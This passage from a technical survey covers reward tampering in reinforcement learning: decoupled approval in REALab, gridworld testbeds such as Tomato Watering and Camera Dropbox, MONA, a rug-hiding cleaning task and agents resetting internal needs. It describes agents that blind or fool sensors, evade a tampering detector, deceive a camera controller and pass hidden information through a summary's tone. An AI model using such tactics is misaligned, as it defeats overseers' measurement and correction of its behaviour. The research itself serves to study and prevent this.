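| Average observed, when it draws the query separately | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With a separate query, the chance of corruption is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, whichever action the agent asks about. Corruption therefore raises both scores by 0.2 × 5 = 1, and working still scores 2 higher.

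The general proof is short. It assumes additive, query-independent corruption, in which each state adds a fixed offset *c*ₛ′ to any score. Writing E for the average over the agent's random choices and the world's, the average update (leaving out the constant *α*) is

E[(*δ*(*s*, *k*) + *c*ₛ′) ∇log *π*(*k* | *s*)]

= E[*δ*(*s*, *k*) ∇log *π*(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*ₛ′] × E[∇log *π*(*k* | *s*)]

= E[*δ*(*s*, *k*) ∇log *π*(*k* | *s*)].

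The second line splits the corruption term into a product of two averages, which is valid because the offset depends on *a*, the gradient depends on *k*, and the agent drew *a* and *k* independently. The third line drops the product because the average of ∇log *π* is always zero. This follows from probabilities summing to 1, since any change that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount.

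Suppose one parameter in the example makes tampering more likely. In a standard policy, its gradient is 0.8 when the agent asks about tampering and −0.2 when it asks about working. An offset of 5 therefore contributes +4 on 20% of steps and −1 on the other 80%, which averages to zero. If the agent asked about the action it took, the offset would appear more often with questions about tampering, and the contributions would no longer cancel.

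The cancellation holds only on average. A single update can still push the policy towards tampering, and larger offsets make learning noisier.

The proof shows that the average update equals the one an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm would make with uncorrupted approval, so decoupling has the same guarantees as that algorithm. If the policy is a mixture of two fixed strategies, the average update always shifts weight towards the one with more approval. Uesato and colleagues cannot prove that a neural network policy reaches the best behaviour, because ordinary policy gradients don't guarantee this.

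The supervisor doesn't have to know which actions corrupt the feedback, only which ones are useful, and Shah regards this as a weak requirement. If the assistant proposes to rewrite the ratings file, the supervisor only has to notice that this wouldn't make the assistant more useful, even if they don't realise it would falsify the ratings. Unlike the tampering detector in REALab, which the agent learned to evade, a supervisor who scores usefulness also gives low marks to unfamiliar kinds of tampering, as long as they don't look useful.

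### Q-learning and the hidden common cause

In the Q-learning version, the agent keeps an estimate of the approval for each action in each state. After each step it moves the estimate for the queried action part of the way towards the observed score:

*Q*(*s*, *k*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *k*) + *α* *d̃*.

It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores. Uesato and colleagues found a toy problem in which drawing the action and the query separately is not enough for such an agent.

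The problem has two states and two actions. The good action has an approval of 1 and always leads to a state with no corruption. The corrupting action has an approval of 0 and always leads to a state that adds 10 to any score. Under any fixed policy, the average observed score is exactly 1 higher for the good action than for the corrupting action, yet the simple algorithm usually ends up preferring the corrupting action.

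For example, suppose the agent takes its favourite action on 95% of steps, asks about it on 95% of steps, and moves an estimate 1% of the way towards each new score. While it favours the corrupting action, the average offset is 9.5. The estimate for the corrupting action settles near 9.5, and the estimate for the good action moves slowly towards 10.5.

Suppose the agent's estimate for the good action has just overtaken its estimate for the corrupting action, at 9.6 against 9.5. The agent now mostly takes the good action, so the average offset drops to 0.5. It asks about the good action on 95% of steps and receives 1.5 on average, so that estimate falls by about 0.08 per step. The estimate for the corrupting action is now just as inflated, but the agent hardly ever asks about that action, so the estimate falls by less than 0.005 per step. Within two steps the corrupting action leads again,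 and the good action needs about a hundred steps to catch up.

The action and the query are independent at any given step, but both depend on the agent's current preferences, which change during training. Over many steps, queries about the corrupting action therefore tend to coincide with corruption, even though they never cause it. Uesato and colleagues warn that, because of this confounding, an algorithm can learn to tamper even when the action it is learning about cannot affect the feedback.

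Their remedy is importance sampling, which divides the step size by the probability of the query. In the example, a rare question about the corrupting action now moves its estimate 20% of the way to its target, and a common question about the good action moves its estimate about 1% of the way. On average, both estimates move 1% of the way at each step. When the good action takes the lead, both estimates fall at about the same speed, so it stays ahead. The agent also keeps a minimum rate of exploration in its queries, so the probability never gets small enough to push the step size above 1.

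With this correction, Uesato and colleagues prove that the difference between the estimates for two actions in the same state converges to the difference in their true approval. The estimates may share an offset, but they rank the actions correctly. The policy-gradient version needs no separate correction, because ∇log *π* equals ∇*π*/*π*, which already divides by the probability of the query.

They ran each algorithm 100 times on the two-state problem, starting from random estimates, and counted the runs in which the agent preferred the good action more than 80% of the time.

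| Algorithm | Runs that favoured the good action |
|---|---|
| Decoupled Q-learning with the correction | 98% |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 15% |
| Q-learning on approval, no decoupling | 0% |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 95% |
| Policy gradient on approval, no decoupling | 0% |

The decoupled policy gradient failed in a few runs because its starting values were so unfavourable that it hardly ever tried the good action.

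Without the correction, the result depends heavily on the agent's initial estimates. When both estimates started at 5, the estimate for the corrupting action stayed higher. When the good action started at 0 and the corrupting one at −1, the agent often learned the right behaviour, because it seldom tampered and so seldom asked about tampering while the scores were inflated. Ordinary approval Q-learning quickly turned to tampering even with these starting values. Uesato and colleagues think that even imperfect decoupling could help in real tasks, especially if the designers have made tampering difficult for an untrained agent.

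### Results in REALab

In Unlock Door, the decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the non-embedded agent, compared with 18% without decoupling. The decoupled Q-learning agent tampered in 12%, compared with 26% without decoupling. In the videos, it walks past registers that the ordinary approval agents would have picked up.

The true returns improved less evenly. The policy-gradient agent earned 13.7, only 0.3 more than without decoupling, and returns varied by up to 1 between training runs. The Q-learning agent's return rose from 9.5 to 11.9. Without the importance-sampling correction, the Q-learning agent tampered in 19% of episodes and earned 10.2, so the correction accounted for about half of the fall in tampering. This suggests that confounding also occurs in a large 3D task.

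The 12% rate is still twice the baseline. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a neural network may weaken the correction because it does not store a separate estimate for each state and action. Shah thinks the excess could be noise. That seems the less likely explanation, since tampering rates for these agents differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, although there were only two runs per agent.

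The simpler Seek-Avoid task gives a different picture.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Non-embedded agent | 1% | 14.1 |
| Ordinary reward learner | 68% | 1.6 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 1% | 10.0 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 1% | 11.6 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 3% | 13.4 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 1% | 14.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 1% | 13.7 |

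In Seek-Avoid, the approval agents barely tampered even without decoupling. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the approver, the network that supplies the scores, which was trained with a penalty for tampering on this task. They add that the penalty may simply have made tampering harder for the agents to discover. The Seek-Avoid results are therefore little evidence about whether decoupling prevents tampering, but they show that the decoupled agents can learn a second task.

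On Seek-Avoid, an approver trained without the penalty tampered often, and so did the agents that learned from its scores. Decoupling keeps corruption from changing what the agent learns, but it cannot make the agent more careful than its supervisor. If the supervisor does not penalize kicking a block aside on the way to an apple, the agent will learn to do it.

### Random decision processes

Uesato and colleagues also compared the two policy-gradient methods on the 1,000 randomly generated problems in which no agent can avoid corruption by sticking to its task. They drew the rewards from a log-normal distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones. The approver was a Q-learning agent trained on the same problem without corruption.

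The decoupled agent reached 80% of the approver's true return in all 1,000 problems, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35% of them. On average, the ordinary agent collected more observed approval but less true approval than the decoupled agent, as the theory predicts.

These problems satisfy the theory's assumptions exactly, because every state has a fixed offset that applies to all questions and a table can hold every value. The 100% success rate is good evidence that the algorithm learns in practice what it should according to the proof, but it is no evidence about worlds where the assumptions fail. REALab is more informative about those worlds, since its physics need not add the same offset to every answer. For example, a displaced query register can change which question the supervisor answers.

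### What the supervisor has to provide

The proofs assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate, meaning that the action with the highest approval is also the best one for the task in the long run. In REALab, the approver was a network that had learned the task through a secure channel, and a designer with such a channel would not need decoupled approval. Using the network is still reasonable in an experiment about incentives, because it shows what the agent learns when the supervisor makes few mistakes, but it does not show how well the method works with human supervisors.

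Even an expert's scores can mislead a less skilled agent. The network estimates how good an action would be if the agent behaved optimally afterwards. A shortcut along a narrow ledge might get a high score because an expert would cross it safely, but a half-trained agent would fall off. Uesato and colleagues say the scores should ideally reflect the agent's current abilities. Supervisors would then have to change their scores as the agent improves, which they may find unnatural.

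The quality of approval may also matter a great deal. In Camera Dropbox, Heath used learned approval without decoupling, and the best agent avoided the hack but rarely did the task. The approval score was the difference between the predictions of two trained models, one estimating how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to belong to a hack.

Decoupling also makes a human supervisor's job harder, because they have to imagine the consequences of an action the agent may not take instead of scoring what they saw happen. The REALab network avoids this difficulty because it has a value for every action. Uesato and colleagues mention two ways to help human supervisors. In amplification, copies of the learned agent assist the supervisor. In debate, the designers structure the task to make the supervisor's judgement as easy as possible.

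People would also have to answer a great many queries. The REALab agents trained for about 100 million steps, with a query at each one. A person answering one query per second would need more than three years without a break. Uesato and colleagues concede that their comparison of methods may not hold when feedback is scarce. They point to other approval-based algorithms that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, partly by using experience that nobody had scored. Those algorithms were not decoupled, so they don't show that decoupled approval can work with so little feedback.

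Imitation may be a simpler solution, since an agent that copies a demonstrator has no score to inflate. With secure demonstrations, the imitation agents in Unlock Door earned slightly more than the decoupled ones. Uesato and colleagues chose approval partly to illustrate that an agent can maximise a reward signal it is able to corrupt and still have no incentive to corrupt it. Approval also lets a supervisor give nearly equal scores when the choice of action hardly matters and very different scores when it does, which directs learning towards the important decisions. Standard imitation treats every departure from the demonstrator alike. Uesato and colleagues expect both approaches to be useful and note that designers can combine them.

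### When corruption is selective or permanent

The cancellation argument fails for self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only when the question is about the same action. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling may still help if the agent rarely takes such actions, but they leave the proof to future work.

A variation on the earlier example shows how this could work. Working still has an approval of 3 and tampering an approval of 1. Suppose tampering always corrupts the next reading, working never does, and the corruption adds *L* only to scores for tampering. An agent that asks about the action it takes observes 1 + *L* for tampering and learns to tamper if *L* is greater than 2. A decoupled agent that tampers on a fraction *p* of steps observes only 1 + *pL* on average, because it is seldom tampering when it asks about tampering. It learns to tamper only if *L* is greater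 than 2/*p*, which is 200 if it tampers on 1% of steps.

This protection weakens as the agent tampers more, and at 20% the threshold is only 10. The calculation assumes that the corruption disappears after one step. But if an assistant has persuaded its user that a good assistant should persuade people, the user may stay persuaded. All later questions about persuasion would then get inflated scores, and the threshold would fall back to 2.

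Shah raises a related problem that applies even to query-independent corruption. Decoupling helps only after the agent has tried tampering, by not encouraging it to do so again. That is probably enough if each act does little damage and the harm comes from repetition, but it does not help if a single act is unacceptable, such as overwriting the source code of the reward function. Shah mentions delegative reinforcement learning as an approach that does not rely on resetting the world after a mistake.

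He is more hopeful about future systems that reason about what to do before they act. If such a system has no incentive to tamper, it might never try. This requires the system to pursue the goal its training rewarded, which Uesato and colleagues do not establish. They list generalisation as an open question, including whether an agent could still have an incentive to tamper if checks prevented tampering during training.

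### Later work

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats decoupled approval as one case of a more general method. It calls part of the world delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily do harm there. Examples are a user's political beliefs and the mechanism that produces an agent's reward. The method scores an action by its effects on everything else, as though the delicate part had developed under some default behaviour. In decoupled approval, that default is the second action drawn from the agent's own policy.

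They add a condition that the earlier work left unstated. Removing an agent's incentive to influence something makes the agent safe only if that thing is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble at random. REALab's registers are fairly stable, since the non-embedded agent disturbs them in only 6% of Unlock Door episodes.

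Their simulation of a system that recommends articles is less stable, because its users become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Even a system that recommended articles at random caused some drift. A decoupled assistant could also change its user's preferences by doing its job.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), a later study led by Uesato, compares two ways of training language models on school mathematics problems: feedback on each step of the work and feedback on the final result. It describes decoupling as "a particularly pure version" of feedback on steps. If a user rates each action by itself, an action that changes the user's later preferences gains nothing from the later ratings. The best models trained with each kind of feedback had similar final-answer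 error rates, 12.9% for steps and 13.8% for results, which is some evidence that judging steps need not make a system less capable. However, the experiments did not involve tampering, and the study warns that mathematics is a favourable case because bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* develops an alternative remedy, in which an agent judges possible changes by its current goals. Shah sees decoupled approval as a way to bring the same idea into deep reinforcement learning, because the supervisor judges the proposal to rewrite the file before the rewrite can affect that judgment.

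The closest thing to a later test comes from *MONA*, which trains agents on far-sighted approval but does not decouple the query from the action. In one experiment on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of a summary with a trial run. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the result became the approval score. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, since the agent can no longer coordinate with its own future self. The agent instead learned to coordinate with the frozen copy by conveying the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, which the copy detected.

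This experiment tests a score based on outcomes, whereas the approver in REALab scored each query from the current state, without running the action. A designer who found it hard to judge untried actions might use trial runs to see what happens, and the loan result shows how that could bring back the reward hacking.

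## Gridworlds where the agent can blind or fool the sensor

Training an agent in REALab took hours in a simulator internal to DeepMind. Several other tampering testbeds are gridworlds, which can run on an ordinary computer. A gridworld is a small grid of cells in which the agent moves to a neighbouring cell at each step. Other cells may hold walls, boxes or tiles with special effects.

### What a small board gains and loses

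Leike and colleagues limited the boards in their safety suite to 10 by 10 cells so that the learning problem would be simple and a failure would have few other explanations. They considered the suite a minimal check, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely on such a board is unlikely to behave safely in a more complicated environment.

On a small enough board, a computer can find the best policy without training an agent. An agent and two identical boxes have fewer than 2,000 possible arrangements on a 4-by-4 board, so a computer can list them all and find the best action in each by value iteration. It starts by giving every arrangement a value of 0, then repeatedly replaces each value with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next arrangement. After *M* rounds, each value is the most reward the agent can collect in the next *M* steps. If the resulting policy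 tampers, the cause cannot be an unlucky training run.

A complete table is practical only for tiny boards. Six blocks on a board of 5 by 7 cells have tens of millions of arrangements, so *DQN agent in toy control problem*, a browser demonstration of such a board, trains a neural network instead.

The main drawback of these gridworlds is that a programmer has to write the corruption by hand. If a tile falsifies the reward, the programmer chose where to put it and how much reward it gives. Kumar and colleagues avoided this in REALab, where corruption results from the simulated physics. In 2017, Leike and colleagues acknowledged that their gridworlds leave out every problem that comes from complexity, and they named 3D worlds with physics as a next step.

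### Tomato Watering

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested the tomato-watering task to Leike and colleagues. The agent waters a tomato plant by walking onto its tile, and at every step each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward at each step is the number of plants that look watered. When the agent stands on the tile that holds a bucket, the bucket covers its head and it sees every plant as watered, although the plants have not changed. The hidden performance function counts the plants that really are watered.

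An honest agent can tend only one plant at a time while the others dry, so it will usually see some dry plants. An agent that stays in the bucket never sees a dry plant, and it collects the highest possible reward for as long as it stays there while the plants dry out. An untended watered plant has an even chance of drying out within about 23 steps and a less than 5% chance of lasting a full 100-step episode.

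Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms on the task. A2C adjusts action probabilities directly, and Rainbow is an improved form of Q-learning. Both learned to earn a high observed reward but did badly on the hidden function, because they modified their observations instead of watering. The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the published curves look more uniform than the full set would. The discarded runs were probably those that failed to learn even the visible reward. Maximising the visible reward took a lot of tuning because random moves explore a board poorly.

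The result is now of historical interest, because both algorithms date from 2016 or 2017 and Ring and Orseau's theory had already predicted what a reward-seeker would do with such a tile. The environment survives in a text version by Çağatan and Zhao.

Leike and colleagues raised the objection that an agent in their task cannot tell the bucket from a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. Both would produce the same observations and the same reward. This is the problem of the mirror-image worlds from the theory of corrupt rewards. An algorithm that learns only from this reward could avoid the bucket only by luck or a built-in bias, so the task is a poor way to rank ordinary algorithms. It is more useful for testing methods that have a second source of information, such as a supervisor who answers questions about hypothetical situations. Decoupled approval is one such method.

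### Tiles that rewrite the reward

The bucket changes what the agent sees, but a tile can also change the reward itself. *AIXIjs* (2017) is a browser program that runs approximations of AIXI, the theoretical optimal learner. In one of its gridworlds, the agent has to find a dispenser that gives reward. The same gridworld contains a tile that replaces every later reward with the largest whole number JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶.

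*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) added three variants. One tile rewrites the reward function so that every state gives the maximum reward. Another makes every observation look as though gold surrounds the agent, and the third rewrites the rule that turns the state of the world into observations. Like the grid of rocks and diamonds from the causal-diagram analysis, these variants separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input.

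The agents chose to tamper in all four cases, but not every time. They planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures up to a fixed horizon, and agents with too little computing power sometimes missed the chance to tamper. With a long enough horizon they tampered consistently, on boards from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 cells. Majha and colleagues give no rates, so the results show that these agents can tamper but not how often they do. The original tile's payoff of 10¹⁶ exceeds any realistic threshold, so it also cannot show how large a payoff an agent needs before it tampers.

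Majha and colleagues also question the fix of rewarding an agent for its beliefs instead of its observations. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for believing that a room is tidy and can inspect its own memory, it could overwrite the stored belief or replace its belief-updating routine with one that always concludes the room is tidy. They diagrammed both attacks but did not simulate them.

### Camera Dropbox

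In all of these worlds the agent only has to reach a tile to tamper, whereas tampering in Camera Dropbox takes a plan made of ordinary moves, each harmless by itself. Farquhar and colleagues say they based the environment on a 2015 model by Stuart Armstrong, who later led the study on learning processes that an agent can rig.

In Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015), a robot pushes blocks around a board with a hole in one corner. Its programmer wants one block in the hole. A camera looks along the bottom row, and a controller switches the robot off as soon as the camera sees a block in the hole. The robot should receive a reward of 1 for finishing the job, but because its surroundings are noisy, each block in the hole triggers that reward with a probability of only 0.99. A second block raises the chance to 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999, and six raise it to 1 − 10⁻¹². If the penalty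 for moving is small enough, the robot gets a slightly higher expected reward by covering the camera's view with one block, pushing the others into the hole unseen, and then pushing in the block that hid them.

A reader proposed switching the robot off whenever anything blocks the camera's view. That would fix this board, but it would not help designers who hadn't noticed the trick. Armstrong meant the model to illustrate how an agent can get around its controller, whatever trick it uses.

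Armstrong later programmed a simplified version and solved it exactly. The post, *Toy model of the AI control problem*, describes how the robot behaves at different planning depths (the number of rounds of value updates).

| Planning depth | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | moves at random |
| 3 | crashes itself quickly, to avoid losing more reward |
| 6 | pushes one box into the hole, and the camera switches it off |
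| 17 | blocks the camera and pushes two boxes into the hole |
| 20 | blocks the camera and pushes every box in, by the most efficient plan |

With the same reward, a robot that planned 6 steps ahead did roughly what its designers wanted, while one that planned 17 steps ahead deceived them.

Camera Dropbox usually has a 4-by-4 board with two boxes. The hole is in the bottom left corner, and a camera beyond the bottom right corner points along the bottom row. The episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole, and each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.01.

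For example, suppose the first box is diagonally next to the hole, the second is diagonally beyond the first, and the agent is immediately to the right of the first box. The agent can push the first box left, walk around to the square above it and push it down into the hole. This takes 4 steps and earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A longer route takes 16 steps.

| Steps | What the agent does | Reward for boxes |
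|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | walks round until it is above the second box | 0 |
| 5–6 | pushes that box down to the bottom row, in front of the camera | 0 |
| 7–10 | pushes the first box left, walks round it and pushes it into the hole unseen | 1 |
| 11–16 | walks to the far side of the blocking box and pushes it into the hole | 1 |

The observed return is 2 − 0.16 = 1.84. The true return is −0.16, because the second box cancels the credit for the first. An agent that looks fewer than 4 steps ahead sees no reward on either route. If it looks 4 to 15 steps ahead, it prefers the short route, because the long one offers at most one box with a larger total step penalty. Once it looks 16 steps ahead, the long route is clearly better.

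### MONA and the planning horizon

MONA combines myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval from an overseer. In state *s*, a MONA agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

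Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer in Camera Dropbox. They computed the best policy for the true reward and set the approval for each action to the true return that this policy would collect afterwards. This overseer needs no rule against blocking the camera. Each step towards the hole along the intended route leaves one fewer step penalty ahead, so approval rises by about 0.01 per step, and a detour to the camera loses that gain. The 0.01 difference is enough to deter an agent that doesn't count the second box.

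The MONA experiments then varied the horizon *M*, the number of future steps whose rewards the agent counts. MONA is the case *M* = 1, and ordinary reinforcement learning is the case where *M* covers the whole episode. With accurate approval, the agent with *M* = 1 pushed in a single box as intended. As *M* grew, the number of starting positions from which the agent blocked the camera also grew.

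Random noise in the approval made short-sighted agents worse at the task, as expected, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 is ninety times as large as the difference between one good step and the next. These agents needed a horizon long enough to include the real reward for a box. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera.

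With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval. A likely reason is that noise can draw an agent into odd positions, some only a few steps from the hack.

Safe horizons therefore lie between the number of steps the task takes and the number the hack takes. To widen this range, Farquhar and colleagues built a version with four translucent boxes, in which the agent needs one, two or three of them to block the camera. When the hack required more boxes, the agent learned it only at longer horizons. Larger boards lengthened both the task and the hack and changed little else. In a world like Tomato Watering, where the bucket may be as close as the nearest dry plant, there may be no safe range. Designers of a real system won't know how many steps its shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues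 recommend estimating that number cautiously.

They also warn that the relation between horizon and safety is only a rule of thumb. They built a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns the best possible return, 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also carry out the first half of a hack, if that half looks good on its own, and then finish it.

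Value iteration computes a value for every arrangement of the board, whereas a neural network learns only from the episodes it is trained on. Farquhar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm also used in REALab. To apply MONA, they cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes and added the approval to the reward. Over ten trials of each method, ordinary PPO learned to block the camera and MONA learned to push in one box.

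An agent might avoid a hack only because it never tries it. To rule this out, the MONA paper starts training from a policy that already blocked the camera every time. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. This is the strongest evidence in the gridworld experiments that MONA changes what training rewards, because the agent was already using the hack when training began.

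The overseer in these experiments knew the complete solution to the task, which a human overseer would not. The agent has no incentive to learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

### When the overseer has to be learned

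In March 2026, Heath published a reproduction of the Camera Dropbox results and an experiment on imperfect overseers. The main figures, 91.5% hacking under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% under MONA with perfect approval, come from data that DeepMind released with its code. Heath reran the exact value-iteration calculation but not the long PPO runs, so the reproduction confirms the percentages from the original runs but does not measure them independently.

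Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with two simple classifiers, one trained to recognise the intended behaviour and the other to recognise the hack.

| | Ordinary PPO | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Does the intended task | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

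The learned overseer eliminated tampering along with most of the useful behaviour. The hack did not return in any of the learned-approval settings Heath tried, which covered horizons of one and four steps, two classifier training-set sizes, and up to 3,072 training steps.

But the best run lasted only 1,536 steps, or about 30 full-length episodes, which is too few to tell a safe agent from an unskilled one. The most useful comparison would be with ordinary PPO and perfect-approval MONA after the same number of steps. If ordinary PPO also never hacked by then, learned approval's 0.0% hacking rate would be almost uninformative. Heath's main comparison instead uses the million-step runs, and most of the new settings had a single run each. Heath adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour.

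Another drawback of the design, which more training would not remove, is that the second classifier needs examples of the hack, so somebody has to know about the hack beforehand. The original overseer required only knowledge of good play, and MONA's main attraction is that it does not depend on recognising bad behaviour.

Farquhar and colleagues had ranked ways of producing approval by how much they depend on what happens after an action. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task themselves and approves only actions that would help. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole episode and scores the result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Heath's classifiers lie in between, since they learn from the moves of completed episodes.

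### A rug that hides dirt from a sensor

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a 5-by-5 board where the agent can fool a sensor in a single move. The board has four dirty cells and a bin. The agent can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts the units of dirt that reach the bin.

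Osei first wrote two fixed policies and ran them on 20 random layouts. One covered dirt and ended with an average sensor score of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The other delivered dirt and ended with an average sensor score of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. The sensor scores are nearly the same, and covering dirt takes much less work than delivering it.

A deep Q-network trained on changes in the sensor score, plus a bonus for approaching dirt or the bin, ended with a sensor score of 23 and a true reward of 0. It used the rug twice and delivered nothing to the bin. Whether this counts as tampering depends on the definition. Osei calls it specification gaming, another name for reward gaming, because the sensor works as designed and its score reaches the agent unaltered. But the rug also hides the dirt from the sensor, much as a box hides the hole from the camera.

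Because the board is so simple, Osei could list every way to raise the sensor score without cleaning. The agent can cover dirt, or it can pick up a unit and never deliver it. If each of these has a cost of 1, then in every episode

rise in sensor score = true reward + total cost.

The equation holds because the agent can cover a unit of dirt, deliver it, or still be carrying it when the episode ends, and each case adds 1 to both sides. Osei then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for each unit of cost. Covering a unit of dirt raises this agent's sensor score by 1 but incurs a penalty of 2, so it reduces the agent's total reward.

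The second agent never used the rug and delivered two of the four units. Its total cost was 1, so it must have ended the episode holding a third unit, although Osei describes its policy as free of abandoned dirt. The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since a sensor score of 23 means that three dirty cells had disappeared from view, but Osei's check of the equation counts only two.

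Demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch for the second agent, probably contributed to the improvement along with the penalty. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the first agent. Osei trained and tested the agent on one fixed layout, so it is unknown whether it would clean a different room honestly.

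The detector in REALab failed because it did not recognise a way of moving blocks that the agent found. Osei's penalty avoids this problem because it covers both ways to cheat that the board allows. Osei's proof would not apply as it stands if the agent could carry several units at once.

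## Agents that can reset their own internal reward

In the gridworlds above, an agent tampers by standing on a tile, blocking a camera or hiding dirt under a rug. In two studies from November 2026, Metoyer instead rewarded agents for satisfying internal needs and gave them an action that satisfies every need at once. With that action available, the agents nearly always failed the task. Unlike the ordinary reward learner in REALab, they also scored poorly on the reward they were trained on, since solving the task would have given them about twice as much.

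### A reward for relieving needs

The reward comes from models of hunger and thirst. In these models, a "drive" measures how far the body's internal state is from its ideal, and an event's reward is the amount by which it lowers the drive (*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines reward as fulfilling a physiological need, and proves that seeking such rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

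Designers sometimes add internal rewards like this because the task gives too little guidance. In DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid library of small grid tasks maintained by the Farama Foundation, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, and it earns nothing until it gets there. Extra rewards can help it on the way, but Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that these rewards often unintentionally change which policies are best. A reward for relieving needs looks safer because an agent cannot relieve more hunger than it has.

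Metoyer's agents have three needs, each a number from 0 to 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a small amount *g* per step.

| Need | What relieves it in DoorKey | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| explore | a view the agent has not yet seen in the episode | 0.1 |
| grasp | picking up an object | 1 |
| open | opening, closing or unlocking a door | 1 |

The drive *D* is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the reward at step *t* is the fall in the drive:

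*r*ₜ = *D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁.

The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key early lowers the grasp need from about 0.5 to 0, which gives a reward of about 0.25. The agent trains on this reward plus the task reward, which is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ time limit) for success and 0 otherwise. DoorKey has a time limit of 640 steps and its shortest solution is typically 17 steps, so a quick success gives a task reward of about 0.98.

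MiniGrid agents have seven actions, and the seventh, "done", otherwise has no effect in these tasks. Metoyer changed it to set all three needs to zero, so taking it on the first step gives a reward of 0.75. This is input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, not the function itself.

### The ceiling on relief

Pressing repeatedly earns no more in total than pressing once. Each reward is the old drive minus the new one, so the rewards over an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. The final drive cannot be below zero, so the total cannot exceed 0.75. For example, suppose *g* is 1/160 and the agent presses on the first step. It earns 0.75. Over the next 16 steps, each need grows to 0.1 and the drive rises to 0.03, so the rewards for those steps add up to −0.03. A second press then earns 0.03, which brings the total back to 0.75.

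The limit also holds when later rewards count for less. With a discount *γ* and an episode of *T* steps, the total is

*D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + … + *γ*ᵀ⁻²*D*ᵀ⁻¹) − *γ*ᵀ⁻¹*D*ᵀ.

Neither subtracted term can be negative, so no policy can collect more than *D*₀ = 0.75, whether or not it uses the reset.

An agent that fails the task therefore earns at most 0.75 in total. Solving the task adds almost 1, but this doesn't prove that solving is better, because the needs grow while the agent walks and the relief can turn negative. To check, Metoyer generated 200 layouts each of DoorKey and KeyCorridor, a second task where the agent fetches a key, opens a locked door and picks up a ball. Metoyer used a search to find the shortest solution to each layout, then replayed these solutions with the needs switched on.

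When the reset was available, the agent did best by pressing it once or twice and then solving the task. This earned a discounted return of at least 1.46 on every layout, nearly twice the 0.75 limit for failing. Without the reset, solving the task could also earn more than 0.75 on every layout at every growth rate used in training. At the fastest rate in DoorKey, 1/20, the shortest path did not beat 0.75 on 35 layouts, where the agent had to drop the key and pick it up again once on the way to do so.

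Metoyer ran these checks after the experiments. They assume an agent that can see the whole grid, while the real agents saw only a 7-by-7 area. This difference matters little, because agents with the same limited view learned to solve the task when they had no reset. An agent with the reset could earn as much by copying them and never pressing it.

### What the agents learned

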